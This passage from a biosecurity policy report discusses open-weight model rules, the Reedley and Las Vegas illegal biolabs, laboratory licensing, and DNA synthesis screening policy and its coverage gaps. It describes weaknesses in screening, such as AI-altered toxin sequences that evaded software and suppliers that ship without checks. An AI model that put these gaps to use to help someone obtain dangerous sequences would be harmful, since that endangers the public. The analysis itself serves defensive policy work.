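Cloud companies can apply checks to foreign models too. Some rent out bare chips and do not see what customers run on them, but others run open-weight models as a service and handle every request. Ansari cites the precedent of Google, which hosts Anthropic's models and checks the images users send them for child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. A government could require domestic hosts to screen requests for signs of weapons work in the same way, wherever the model came from. Ansari also cites research suggesting that many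 countries have little influence over training, so regulating how people use models may be their only real power.

### Should governments limit open releases?

Supporters of open models argue that researchers need the weights to examine how a model works, repeat each other's experiments and test safety claims independently of the developer. A hosted model can change or disappear during a study. Supporters also see open models as a check on the power of a few large companies, because a start-up can adapt a published model without depending on a competitor's prices and rules. They add that outsiders can find security flaws the developer missed, and that security teams can keep sensitive data on their own machines and continue working if a provider cuts off their access.

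The NTIA, a US government agency, recommended in 2024 that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Many defenders of these models also argue that what matters is how much a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. Most models probably add very little.

Supporters of limits reply that a published model cannot be recalled, whereas a provider that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can block that ability the same day. This also weakens the comparison with open-source software. Finding a flaw in software helps because users can install the fix, but a malicious user has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

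The two sides disagree most about whether limits in one country would achieve anything. Ansari cites an argument that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. If domestic developers held back a model and a foreign developer published an equally capable one nine months later, the restriction would have delayed access by nine months. The delay could be worthwhile if vaccine developers and security teams used the time well, but the country's own researchers and start-ups would also have gone without the model during that time.

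A general ban on open weights therefore looks hard to justify, especially for small models that people can already get from many countries. There is a much stronger case for pre-release testing of the most capable models and of specialised biological models that could help with weapons. These tests would delay few releases, and regulators have no comparable chance to act once a model is published.

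## Do governments know which biological laboratories exist?

The United States has no complete list of the laboratories that hold pathogens, even though a laboratory should be easier to find than an AI model on a private computer because it takes up space, uses electricity and produces waste. In the two best-known recent cases, in Reedley, California, and Las Vegas, Nevada, officials learned of the laboratory by accident or from a tip.

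### A garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules in the small town of Reedley, saw a green garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been vacant for over a decade. The people inside let her in, and she found freezers, biohazard signs, about 1,000 mice, and women in lab coats packing goods. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes the discovery.

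Harper alerted Fresno County and the FBI. Local officials say that about two months later the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction. On 16 March 2023 officials returned with a warrant and found thousands of vials. Some were labelled with the names of pathogens in English or Mandarin, others had codes that nobody has fully deciphered, and many had no label.

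The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, visited from 2 to 4 May. Local officials told the committee that they had asked for help for months, that CDC staff had hung up on them, and that the agency responded only after their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The CDC disputes this, and told Newsweek that the committee's report contained many inaccuracies and wrongly implied that the agency could investigate the building or seize samples on its own authority.

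The CDC used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. It tested none of the samples, even after local officials offered to pay. A CDC official wrote that there was no urgent need, because most of the material the agency could identify was outside its authority or not a serious threat to public health.

In July, while clearing the building under a court order, local officials and contractors reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed bags inside. They emailed the CDC one afternoon but had destroyed the contents by the time it replied the next morning. The committee has written statements about the label but no photograph, and the CDC official who replied did not recall seeing it. Nobody can now establish whether the freezer held Ebola virus. The evidence for the other pathogens is only somewhat better, because it also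 rests on labels written by people who ran a fraudulent business.

KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026) reports that inspecting and clearing the site took 76 days and involved 14 agencies.

### Earlier chances to notice

Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, had previously run a similar one in Fresno through his company Universal Meditech. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme* (2026) reports that a customer's 2022 lawsuit against the company led to a court-ordered inspection. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, the inspectors found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers inside refrigerators. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

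Other organisations had contact with the company. A public job agency that subsidises employers supplied some of its workers, and accredited American laboratories sold it pathogens. Zhu was using a false name and was wanted in Canada, where a court had ordered him to pay 330 million Canadian dollars for stealing intellectual property. Each organisation knew only part of this, and apparently none was responsible for checking whether the company was fit to hold pathogens.

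Zhu's business was also at or above the top of the budget range for a small actor, with millions of dollars in sales, several employees and more than 30 refrigerators and freezers. A person with 40,000 dollars and one freezer would not have customers who might sue them or need to rewire a warehouse.

### The garage in Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, a centrifuge and vials of unknown liquids in a locked garage. The house belonged to a company registered under the alias of Zhu, who had been in custody since October 2023. ABC News' *1,000 samples sent for testing after possible biological lab found* (2026) reports that investigators sent more than 1,000 samples for testing.

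Accounts of how the case began differ slightly. ABC News' sources describe a call about a code violation, while KTNV reports a tip from someone who worked at the house. *From Reedley to Las Vegas* (Honeyman, Moa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cleaner entered the garage in April 2025, noticed a foul smell and fell ill five days later with muscle aches, fatigue and breathing difficulty. Others also reported illness, and at least one went to hospital with a severe respiratory condition.

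Honeyman and colleagues argue that a five-day delay suggests an infection, because chemicals would probably have acted sooner. An infection would be weak evidence that the garage was the source, since people catch respiratory infections in many places. No diagnosis was public when they wrote.

The test results were less alarming than the search. RedState's *UPDATE: Test Results Are In for Las Vegas 'Bio-Lab' Investigation* (2026) reports that the samples included materials for COVID and pregnancy tests, compounds for influenza vaccines, and human blood and urine. It quotes the FBI's Christopher Delzotto as saying the contents could not have harmed the community. The FBI traced some samples to people connected with local medical facilities, according to KNPR's *Nevada biolab probe, detention center lawsuit and Reno police leave* (2026).

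However, many samples had decayed too far for the FBI to say for certain what they had contained. The tests therefore support the claim that the garage was not dangerous when agents searched it, but they are weaker evidence of its condition nine months earlier, when the cleaner went in. The decay also suggests that the garage was used more for storage than for experiments.

The authorities could probably have found this site much sooner. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said anyone searching records on Google could have made the connection, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). Zhu's lawyer said his client was not involved in any laboratory at the house. Whoever was responsible, checking the other properties of a man arrested over an unlicensed laboratory would have cost little and needed no new technology.

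### What the prosecution established

In May 2026 a federal jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California reports in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* that he fraudulently sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million and lied to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity. He imported faulty tests from China and sold them as American-made.

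The court has postponed his sentencing more than once. In late October, KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that his motion for a new trial was set for 16 November and his sentencing for 14 December. His partner, Zhaoyan Wang, faces charges in the same case but has fled to China.

None of the 12 counts was for possessing pathogens or running a laboratory. Nine concerned wire fraud, two faulty medical devices and one the lie to the FDA. The CDC had found insufficient evidence that Zhu's company broke the rules on importing infectious agents or on the most dangerous pathogens, although the House committee says it later found proof of illegal imports. The authorities closed the laboratory under local public nuisance rules and convicted its operator of fraud, but they might have had far fewer grounds to prosecute him if he had sold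 nothing.

### Was it a weapons programme?

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that, with the exception of Ebola, the pathogens named on the labels were "inconsistent with the operation of a bioweapons program". Most could seriously harm individuals but were unlikely to kill large numbers of people. The committee still considered them dangerous, noting that in 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious group sickened more than 700 people in Oregon with salmonella bought from an American laboratory.

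In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) disputes the committee's inference. She argues that the committee wrongly assumes China would use biological weapons only for mass killing, when it could use less lethal agents to target a politician or strain the health system. She adds that the two sites could have been testbeds for weapons designed with AI. But she accepts that nobody can be certain of Zhu's intentions and that he may simply be an opportunistic criminal.

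Howell is right that the choice of pathogens cannot rule out a hostile purpose. The committee also found more than $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks, and no clear reason why a seller of fake tests would need the mice or most of the pathogens. But neither she nor the committee gives direct evidence of weapons work, and there is none for the AI testbed idea. A failed or fraudulent diagnostics business explains much of what investigators found. Zhu's companies had advertised tests for malaria and hepatitis, the CDC thought the tuberculosis and COVID samples looked like patient specimens rather than cultures, and the Las Vegas garage held materials for test kits.

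Regulators have reason for concern even though the motive is uncertain. A laboratory with a hostile purpose could have operated in the same warehouse for just as long, and carelessly stored pathogens can infect workers and neighbours whatever the owner intends.

### What US rules cover

The United States has no general federal law on laboratory safety and security that carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The report describes the Federal Select Agent Program, the registration scheme for agents such as anthrax bacteria and ricin, as a partial exception. Registered organisations must have security plans, and people who handle the agents must pass a federal background check.

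In the early 2020s, about 230 organisations were registered with the program. Registration lasts up to three years, so inspecting each organisation once per renewal would mean roughly 75 inspections a year, which is manageable. But the list of pathogens that require registration is deliberately short. It leaves out HIV, tuberculosis and nearly everything else named on the Reedley labels, so a private company could hold those pathogens without registering.

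The main safety guidelines, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, cover far more pathogens. They set out four levels of precautions, from basic good practice to the sealed facilities that researchers use for viruses such as Ebola. The guidelines are advisory, though some funding agencies require grant recipients to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector, where grant conditions often don't apply.

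*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, contains the newest rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Examples include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review any project that might produce such a result before a federal agency can fund it.

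Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into these categories, and the panel may audit up to 25% of the negative answers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive such funding, including universities, must also report their privately funded work of this kind every year.

Institutions without federal funding face no such duty. The policy "strongly encourage[s]" them to adopt similar procedures, and failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for grants. That might influence a biotechnology start-up hoping for a government contract, but not someone who never intends to apply.

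In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. The July 2026 policy sets no binding rules for such research. Its first footnote says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would need new legislation, and that a working group from several agencies will explore measures that also cover privately funded work. The group had not yet made proposals when the policy was issued.

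Even if Congress had extended these rules to everyone, they might not have covered Reedley. They concern experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and nobody has shown that Zhu's company ran any. They would not apply to a lab that only stored vials of HIV or tuberculosis.

### Licences in Canada and notification in Britain

Canada regulates possession much more broadly. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, requires a licence to possess, use, store or import human pathogens in Risk Groups 2, 3 and 4, regardless of who funds the work. These groups range from agents that rarely cause serious disease to the most dangerous ones. People who work with the agents most easily used as weapons also need a security clearance. Inspectors from the Public Health Agency of Canada can enter laboratories, but they need consent or a warrant to enter a home.

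Britain relies more on notification. Employers must tell the Health and Safety Executive before they first use or store pathogens in Hazard Groups 2 to 4 at a site. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, occupiers of premises must also notify the Home Secretary before keeping any pathogen or toxin that appears on a security list. The police can then ask who has access and require better security.

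| System | Who must register or accept checks | Would it have applied to Reedley? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Select Agent Program | Anyone holding a listed agent | Only if a listed agent was present |
| US policy of July 2026 | Institutions with federal life sciences funding | No, unless the company took such funding |
| Canada | Almost anyone working with Risk Groups 2 to 4 | Yes, if the labels were accurate |
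| Britain | Employers using Hazard Groups 2 to 4, and anyone holding agents on the security list | Yes, if the labels were accurate |

Canada had about 1,000 active licences in 2020. At the same rate per person, the United States would have nearly 9,000, whereas its select agent program covers about 230 organisations. The number of laboratories would be higher still, because one licence can cover many rooms at a university. A US system like Canada's would greatly expand federal oversight, mostly of hospitals, companies and universities that pose little danger.

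### Does a licence system find people who never apply?

Licensing alone does not tell a government which biological laboratories exist, because the agency learns only about people who apply. Someone like Zhu, who used a false name and moved when he faced a lawsuit, might not have applied. His case does not test the Canadian system, because he entered the United States in 2015, the year Canada's licensing took full effect.

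Licensing can still give suppliers a simple way to screen customers, since they can refuse to send pathogens to a buyer without a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that Americans must show photo identification to buy certain cold medicines that can be made into methamphetamine, but that no federal rule requires it for buying most pathogens. A licence check might have stopped Zhu's purchases from American laboratories or exposed his false identity. It would not cover pathogens that are stolen or collected from nature, and purchases of synthetic DNA need separate rules.

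The other benefit of licensing is speed once somebody reports a site. Harper first entered the warehouse in December 2022, but the full inspection took until March and the CDC came only in May. Officials spent much of that time working out which agency was responsible and what law the company had broken. Under a licensing law, an inspector could check the address against a register and treat unlicensed possession as an offence in itself. On the three tests of monitoring, licensing improves timeliness more than it improves coverage of people who hide.

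Regulators could also estimate how many laboratories they are missing, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team looks for unlicensed laboratories in waste disposal records and finds $n_1$ of them, another uses suppliers' sales records and finds $n_2$, and $m$ laboratories appear on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the total number is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

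For example, if one team found 40 laboratories, the other found 30, and 6 were on both lists, the estimate would be 200 laboratories. The two teams together would have found 64, leaving about 136 unknown. The true number would probably be higher than 200, because a laboratory careless enough to appear in one set of records is more likely to appear in the other, and careful operators might appear in neither.

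No such estimate seems to exist for the United States. Two discoveries are too few to provide one, and they are a biased sample because a hose, a bad smell and sick visitors drew attention to them. A small, tidy laboratory in a spare room could exist for years without any of these signs.

### Local inspections and bills in Congress

In January 2024, Fresno County's supervisors acted without waiting for the federal government and approved an ordinance that requires annual inspections of private laboratories and gives health officials wider powers to enter them. By February 2026, only five of the county's 15 cities had joined, according to KVPR. The city of Fresno has also adopted its own ordinance.

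Annual visits can find unsafe storage at laboratories the county knows about. But a county has little power over a business that moves 20 miles to a city with no ordinance, or to another state, as the Las Vegas case illustrates. County Supervisor Nathan Magsig called the result a patchwork and asked for federal rules.

Two bills in Congress respond to Reedley. According to Howell, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act (H.R. 5747) would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a federal team to respond when officials identify a suspicious one. The STOP Health Threats Act (H.R. 3099) would give local police and emergency workers training and equipment to recognise such sites. Both were in a subcommittee in February 2026. In May, after the verdict, Jim Costa's office was still urging Congress to act (*Costa, Valadao Call for Passage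 of Public Health Lab Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The second bill fits the evidence better, because local people noticed both laboratories before any federal agency did. The first bill could fix the confusion over who responds, which was the worst failure in Reedley. One weakness is its focus on high-containment laboratories, which, unlike a warehouse with failing freezers, are built to keep dangerous pathogens in. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether the federal team could respond to any site with suspected pathogens.

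Howell wants Congress to go further by requiring buyers of dangerous pathogens outside the select agent list to identify themselves and have their purchases reported, strengthening protection for whistleblowers, and possibly creating a separate regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The purchase rules and whistleblower protection look most useful against small actors. Zhu's workers knew that the business was dishonest, but several testified that they feared losing their jobs or being hurt. With a confidential way to report the company and some protection from dismissal, they might have alerted the authorities before the authorities noticed the hose, though these measures would not help detect a person who works alone.

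## Can screening DNA orders catch a small actor?

Someone who never applies for a laboratory licence may still have to order DNA, and the supplier then learns who they are and which sequence they want. Few other purchases in biology reveal as much about a person working alone. But this information is useful only if the supplier checks orders and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

### From order to delivery

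A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a text file containing a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. If the supplier screens its orders, it first runs software that compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff at companies like his investigate any match. They look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

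A match to a dangerous organism's DNA proves little by itself, because harmless relatives share many of the same sequences. US guidance from 2010 used a "Best Match" method, which automatically classified an order by a single match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, instead had a person assess the complete list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

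Suppliers also need to know what belongs in the database. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that in 2023 the US government widened its definition of a sequence of concern to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated organism. That definition is hard to apply because a supplier has to judge what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. A federal standard based on function was due to take effect on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to comply.

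Checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence. Free software can screen sequences in seconds, but a reviewer verifying a buyer has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study in which verification cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at similar or better accuracy. A typical order for a gene-length piece of DNA costs $70 to $210, so human review would add 7% to 20% to the price of a single order, and AI-assisted review about 1% to 2%.

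The customer check is hardest for small actors, who may have no employer, publications or institutional address. An honest two-person start-up may lack these too, so their absence doesn't show that a buyer is malicious.

### Why this chokepoint suits small actors

Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 possible points for intervening in a biological weapons project, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Many other supplies have substitutes. Hobbyists, for example, make food for bacteria from ordinary ingredients. But making long, accurate DNA takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control, so most small actors have to buy it, and only about 200 companies in the world sell gene-length pieces.

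Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The 2002 poliovirus synthesis cost about $300,000, but IFP says the DNA for it would now cost less than $1,000. Someone with $40,000 could easily afford that, so a supplier's refusal to sell may be a bigger barrier than the price.

Screening DNA orders would not have stopped the best-known biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters all used bacteria they could get without synthetic DNA. Screening protects against a different route, building a weapon from synthetic DNA, which no attacker is known to have taken but which may become easier as AI systems get better at guiding people through laboratory work. Sentinel Bio's own research found that live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, because someone who has a pathogen does not need to build one.

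### The US policy of November 2026

The US government has moved slowly from advice to requirements. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private companies in the mid-2000s. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a later executive order made screening a condition of federal funding. Under the resulting 2024 framework, suppliers could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and they vouched for their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

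The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies called "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

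- send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who the customer is;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A screener is a service that compares orders with the list of sequences of concern. NIST, the government's measurement agency, will write the standards, maintain the list and the matching method, and test both screeners and suppliers. This should make results more consistent, since previously two suppliers could give different answers about the same sequence and both claim to follow the rules.

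The length limit is also stricter. The 2024 framework initially had suppliers examine stretches of 200 nucleotides, while the COVID virus's genome has about 30,000.

Reporting may matter most for catching a small actor. Verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concern they cannot resolve. The police could then act on suspicious orders that suppliers would once have only refused. AI companies in the United States have no comparable duty to report a customer who asks for help with a pathogen.

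The penalties apply to whoever receives the federal money. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027.

These penalties give a university a strong reason to comply, but they don't affect someone who pays with savings. That person can still legally buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the 2025 order asked officials to extend screening to people without federal funding. NSTM-6 says only that agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI points out that this has no enforcement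 mechanism.

There could still be an indirect benefit, because a supplier that has to screen orders from universities may find it simplest to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes this will happen, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

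NIST may also not get the money it needs to carry out the policy, because its duties are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has to do a great deal in a short time. A future administration could revise the policy without approval from Congress.

### Machines that make DNA on the spot

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers but not each use of them. Under NSTM-6, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. It may work offline only in limited circumstances, under conditions that NIST has verified. If this works, the machine will give regulators roughly the same protection as a mail-order supplier does.

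The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about those already in use, and 王 reports that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. The rules again do not cover private buyers.

IFP says that few benchtop DNA synthesizers are in use today, but that they are on course to make longer sequences and become more common. Building controls into new machines is much easier than adding them to thousands that customers already own, which is a reason to act early. Cryptographic methods can allow screening on a machine with no internet connection. But as of November 2026, Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

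### Two bills that would go further

Congress could require suppliers to screen every order, whoever pays for it. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar backs it. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also set up a testing programme for biosecurity tools at NIST and require the government to review its existing powers over biology, then start closing the gaps.

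The House bill, H.R. 10197, has the more limited stated purpose of improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis in domestic and foreign trade. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), members from both parties introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a House bill by August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, apparently this one, as narrower than the Senate's.

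The requirement to screen private orders matters much more for catching small actors than the Senate bill's wider review. The review could still help with other gaps, such as the confusion over which agency was responsible for the Reedley laboratory.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and get the result passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will have to introduce the legislation again. NTI says the law should cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. It also says Commerce should issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. If the law passed in early 2027, the rules would be due by early 2028.

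Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and security experts in signing an open letter asking Congress to require it. Leaders of American companies that make DNA signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace an order later.

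DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to ask for regulation. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a competitor that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, propose that the industry develop enforceable standards. A law would remove the advantage of skipping screening, at least among the companies it covers. Gammack also mentions a California bill, AB 1864, with similar requirements, but he prefers a national law because a company can easily ship DNA across a state line.

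### Suppliers in other countries

A national law covers only some of the suppliers that can ship DNA to a small actor. IFP estimates that 25% of the companies selling gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If there are about 200 companies in total, that would be roughly 50 in the United States, 66 in China, 22 in the European Union and 62 elsewhere.

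| Place | Share of gene-length suppliers | Rules in 2026 | Do they require screening of private orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Binding for buyers with federal research money | No, but two bills address synthesis security |
| China | 33% | Voluntary screening by some large companies | No |
| European Union | 11% | Screening provisions in the planned Biotech Act | Not yet |
| United Kingdom | Not given separately | Guidance since 2024, with mandatory screening a stated priority | Not yet |
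| New Zealand | Not given separately | Screening requirements in proposed legislation | Not yet |

The European Commission's Biotech Act is mostly about reducing regulation, but it includes DNA screening as a security measure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to consider biological risks, but no EU law yet requires anyone to screen DNA orders, as the German article *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* points out. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) lists New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill among recent proposals, alongside an international standard for DNA synthesis (ISO 20688-2) that has a section on biosecurity.

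Britain has guidance for suppliers and has said it wants to make screening mandatory. An analysis that IFP cites estimated the benefit there at £3.50 for every £1 spent. It is plausible that the benefits exceed the costs, because screening is cheap and pandemics are extremely expensive, but the exact ratio depends on guesses about how often an attack would happen without screening.

China matters most because it has the most suppliers. Two of its biggest, BGI and GenScript, have links to the IGSC and its voluntary screening system, but China has no mandatory national one. ChinaTalk argues that screening would be a good subject for talks between the two governments. Each country benefits from its own screening whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other as it would in an arms control deal. China already checks the identity of much of its population for other purposes, which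 could make customer screening easier.

Rich countries can put some pressure on foreign suppliers through trade. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions for selling to American buyers may spread screening abroad without a treaty. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to one German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The effect should be strongest on companies that want those customers, because a small company that doesn't want them would lose little by not screening.

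Checking parcels at the border is a weak substitute for screening orders. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but they have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Lab-made genetic material can look like a routine sample, and an agent who opens the parcel doesn't have the supplier's record of the sequence.

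### What tests of screening have found

Researchers have tested whether suppliers notice orders they should question, with poor results. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though other experts disputed its methods. IFP says that several unpublished studies, with extensive involvement from industry and government, support the general conclusion. Its authors worked on one of them and reviewed evidence from two others (2023 and 2024).

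They also ran a small test in 2025, in which a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to their shared office without asking any questions. This shows that a buyer with no laboratory address could receive such material unchallenged, though a short fragment is not a virus and one order is little evidence about a whole industry.

Some suppliers that claimed to meet the 2024 framework also did badly in independent tests. NSTM-6 addresses this by having NIST test suppliers instead of relying on their claims.

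In another test, published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft's chief scientist Eric Horvitz checked whether common screening programs recognised more than 70,000 AI-altered versions of 72 controlled toxins. *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* reports that, depending on the program, the software missed anywhere from a large share to nearly all of these versions. The developers then released a patch, which caught some of the missed versions but not all.

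Missing these sequences would matter less if the altered toxins didn't work. The German article says the toxins kept their function. IFP is more cautious, citing laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, altered in a similar way, did not reliably keep theirs. IFP therefore sees AI-altered sequences as a smaller problem today than suppliers that do not screen at all, though it expects this to change as design tools improve.

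Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, acknowledge that newer DNA assembly techniques and AI design weaken current screening. They report that developers are working on screening ever shorter pieces of DNA, and that one tool, SecureDNA, can already check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. Others, including the company Fourth Eon Bio, which Sentinel Bio funds, are building software that predicts what a sequence does instead of only looking for a resemblance to a known threat. There is also early work on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare suspicious orders.

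Sentinel Bio has a stake in the success of screening, which makes its doubts more credible. Monrad and colleagues say they may give screening lower priority if technical progress makes it less reliable than they had hoped.

### Why 80% coverage does not mean 80% detection

Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. The share of dangerous orders that such a system would catch depends on how buyers choose a supplier, so it may not be close to 80%.

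Let $c$ be the share of suppliers that screen and $m$ the share of dangerous orders that their screening misses. If every buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance of catching a dangerous order is $c(1-m)$. With 80% coverage and a 10% miss rate, that is 72%. Now suppose that a share $k$ of dangerous buyers can tell which suppliers do not screen, and buy from them. The chance becomes

$$P = (1-k) \times c \times (1-m)$$

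If half of the buyers can tell, $P$ falls to 36%. If all of them can, $P$ falls to zero, even though 80% of suppliers still screen and their software works as well as before.

People also measure coverage in different ways. ChinaTalk says that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. Sentinel Bio's goal is based on the number of companies, and it could still be far off because capacity is concentrated in large ones. If 40 large suppliers out of 200 had 80% of the capacity and only they screened, just 20% of suppliers would be screening. A small actor needs one modest order, so the number of companies willing to fill it matters more than how much DNA each could make.

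Mandatory screening in the United States, China and the EU would cover about 69% of suppliers by number, if every company obeyed. For coverage to pass 80%, more than a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen orders, either voluntarily or because their countries require it.

### Why reporting matters as much as refusal

Sentinel Bio worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model a buyer who can try again after being refused. At each stage, the buyer may give up, find a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or attract police attention. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%.

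A simpler model shows why. Let $d = c(1-m)$ be the chance that a supplier catches an order, and let $r$ be the chance that being caught ends the project, because the police step in or the buyer loses heart. Otherwise the buyer tries another supplier at random. The probability of eventually getting the DNA is then

$$A = \frac{1-d}{1-d+dr}$$

The table uses a miss rate of 10% and two invented values of $r$.

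| Suppliers that screen | Caught on the first order | Stopped in the end if $r$ is 10% | Stopped in the end if $r$ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 8% | 29% |
| 80% | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 47% | 82% |

With $r$ at 50%, raising coverage from 10% to 20% stops another 5% of buyers, while raising it from 80% to 100% stops another 26%. When coverage is high, a buyer has fewer chances to succeed before an attempt gets them into trouble.

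The table also shows that refusing orders achieves little without follow-up. At 80% coverage, screening stops 20% of buyers if one catch in ten ends the project, and 56% if half do. If no catch ended a project ($r = 0$), every persistent buyer would eventually succeed unless screening caught every order. The reports to the FBI could therefore be the most valuable part of NSTM-6, if staff there have time to read them.

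### Keeping buyers guessing

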